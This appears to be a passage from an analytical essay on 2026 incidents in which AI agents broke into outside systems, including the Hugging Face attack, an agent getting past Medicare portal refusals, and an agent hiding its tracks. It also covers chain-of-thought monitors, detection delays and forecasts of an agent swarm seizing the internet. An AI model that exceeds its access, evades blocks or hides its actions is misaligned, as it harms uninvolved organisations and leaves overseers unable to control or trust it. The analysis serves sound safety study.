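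On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. They caught it through general network monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people being careful.

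Careful people defend well against a single attempt but much less well against hundreds. The agent's attempt to cover its tracks also shows that an attacker can have reasons to avoid attention other than fear of prison. The agent had reason to hide because exposure would have made the maintainer less likely to accept the code.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began in June, when OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities. On 18 June the agent requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal refused some of its requests. The agent found a way around the refusals and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests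 this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The harm was small. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents had visited appear to have given out only public information.

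Nobody in the Australian government noticed the break-in. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during a review that it had started after the Hugging Face attack, and reported it 30 days later, 84 days after it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says the company wrote to a public mailbox that researchers usually use to report vulnerabilities. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took another five days to tell the country's signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra.

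An access block is a very basic target-side limit, and here it failed against an agent whose only task was to look something up. Containment played no role, because nobody knew there was anything to contain. The harm was limited because the portal held little sensitive information and the agent was looking for statistics. The government is now moving the data from the old portal to a better protected site.

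| Case | First intrusion or attempt | Who noticed | What kept the harm down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 July | The agents had no use for damage, many runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access |
| Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic, on 24 July | The models were looking only for a flag, and one stopped by itself |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped the runs |
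| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, on 11 August | The agent wanted statistics, and the portal held little sensitive data |

### What remains untested

Nobody knows whether these agents would have done worse things under other conditions. METR had proposed studying that question in investigations of this kind, but its agreement with OpenAI did not include it. The tasks never rewarded destruction, so they cannot show how an agent would behave if erasing a hospital's records helped it reach its goal.

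The developers ended runs without first threatening to do so, so there is no evidence about whether the prospect of shutdown would have deterred an agent. None of the four cases involved industrial machinery, and no victim had to restore an essential service.

A small test of recovery inside OpenAI went poorly. OpenAI took its compromised package service offline on 5 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up a new message board. If this cycle had continued, with two days of repair for every day of security, the service would have been secure a third of the time. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator privileges. These agents were working from inside OpenAI's network, which made their return much easier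 than it would be for an outsider. Still, optimists who rely on recovery need it to work against an attacker that returns within a day, which is faster than any attacker Ukraine's telephone companies faced.

### Two readings of the incidents

One reassuring interpretation is that the harm was small and the people responsible reacted well. All three testing organisations stopped the tests, looked for the cause and published what they found. OpenAI restricted access to the model that drove the attack, paused some training of models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitors that read the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. If a monitor raises a severe alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

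Another argument for the reassuring reading is that the worst cases happened with safeguards off. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT service. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The political commentator Richard Hanania compares the tests to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He adds in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026) that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent early, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

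The comparison with crash tests fits the missing safeguards, but a crash test stays on the test track, and these agents reached companies that had not agreed to take part. The Medicare agent was not in a hacking test at all. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. It would cut the 700 that attacked Hugging Face to seven, although so few might never have found each other. Such safeguards also protect only against models run by a responsible company, and OpenAI itself expects downloadable models to reach similar abilities soon.

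The incidents can be read as worrying partly because hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked for days on breaking into another company to investigate a scorer, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that the company missed or did not act on. Two of the other three cases were also discovered late. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months and the Medicare one for 54 days, far above Mandiant's median of 11 days.

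The way the quieter cases were discovered is more troubling than the delays. Developers found Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare one only because they had kept records of their agents' actions and went back to read them. The attack on Hugging Face, which was too conspicuous to miss, prompted them to look. No one inclined to check would have such records for a rogue copy outside a developer's control or a downloaded model run at home, so the known cases are a minimum.

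The first reading is right that the harm was small, and the second is right that the victims' defences had little to do with it. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days and a maintainer refused the code, so the target-side limits did work in those two cases. In the others, the harm stayed small mainly because the agents happened to have tasks that gave them no reason to cause more. Those cases are therefore weak support for the optimist's claim that the old limits would hold against a misaligned AI.

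### Forecasts of a major attack

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes his estimate of "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". It also cites an Axios report that AI companies were privately preparing for a public backlash after a disaster. Many insiders expected such a disaster within the same period, most likely a cyberattack on financial services, internet access or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that it did not treat such scenarios as inevitable.

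The Hugging Face attack partly supports Amodei's warning, because hundreds of agents organised themselves and found previously unknown flaws. But they controlled 41 servers at one company, and they ran on OpenAI's computers only for as long as OpenAI's tests lasted. A swarm that took over the internet would need its own computing power and would have to survive a worldwide effort to remove it. Even the damage Amodei mentioned would be about as much as all 24 of Johansmeyer's events combined, a huge loss but well short of a civilizational catastrophe.

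Axios also asked more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security what they expected. According to ot.gr's summary, they foresaw constant and highly disruptive attacks over the following 18 months, and considered frequent outages the good outcome. They cited a shortage of people who understand AI, and more vulnerabilities across government and business than anyone could fix. In November, the investment firm Bridgewater said it was managing money on the basis of a one in three chance of an attack that destabilises the economy within a year. This is a planning assumption, and investors have good reason to prepare for bad outcomes that will probably not happen.

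Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea of a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched". Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks that talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the states and criminals who already use AI. But in a Financial Times article relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he also said the situation was less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He thinks defenders could win but expects that they will not. He worries most about industrial equipment, which owners often protected poorly because attacking it used to take rare expertise, whereas hackers can now have a language model read the manuals.

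The sceptics' best numbers come from Orange Cyberdefense, which tracks cyber extortion. It counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace 2026 would end with about 10,000, a rise of 41%, only slightly faster than the average of 36% a year since 2020. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but Orange found no case in which AI ran the attack. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, says that hackers still use AI mainly for phishing, because they have little reason to pay for an advanced exploit when a deceptive email works. He makes an exception for the leading states, which he suspects of stockpiling exploits for later.

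These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different events. Notch doubts that AI agents will take over the internet, while Bridgewater's forecast would come true if a hostile state used AI to cripple the banks. Extortion figures are weak evidence for or against either forecast, since criminals who want a ransom are the attackers least likely to cause a collapse.

A 2027 without such an attack would be only weak evidence against Bridgewater's estimate of a one in three chance. If somebody thought that estimate and a sceptic's estimate of one in fifty were equally likely to be right, a year without an attack would lower their confidence in Bridgewater's figure only from 50% to about 40%, because such a year has a 67% chance under the first estimate and a 98% chance under the second.
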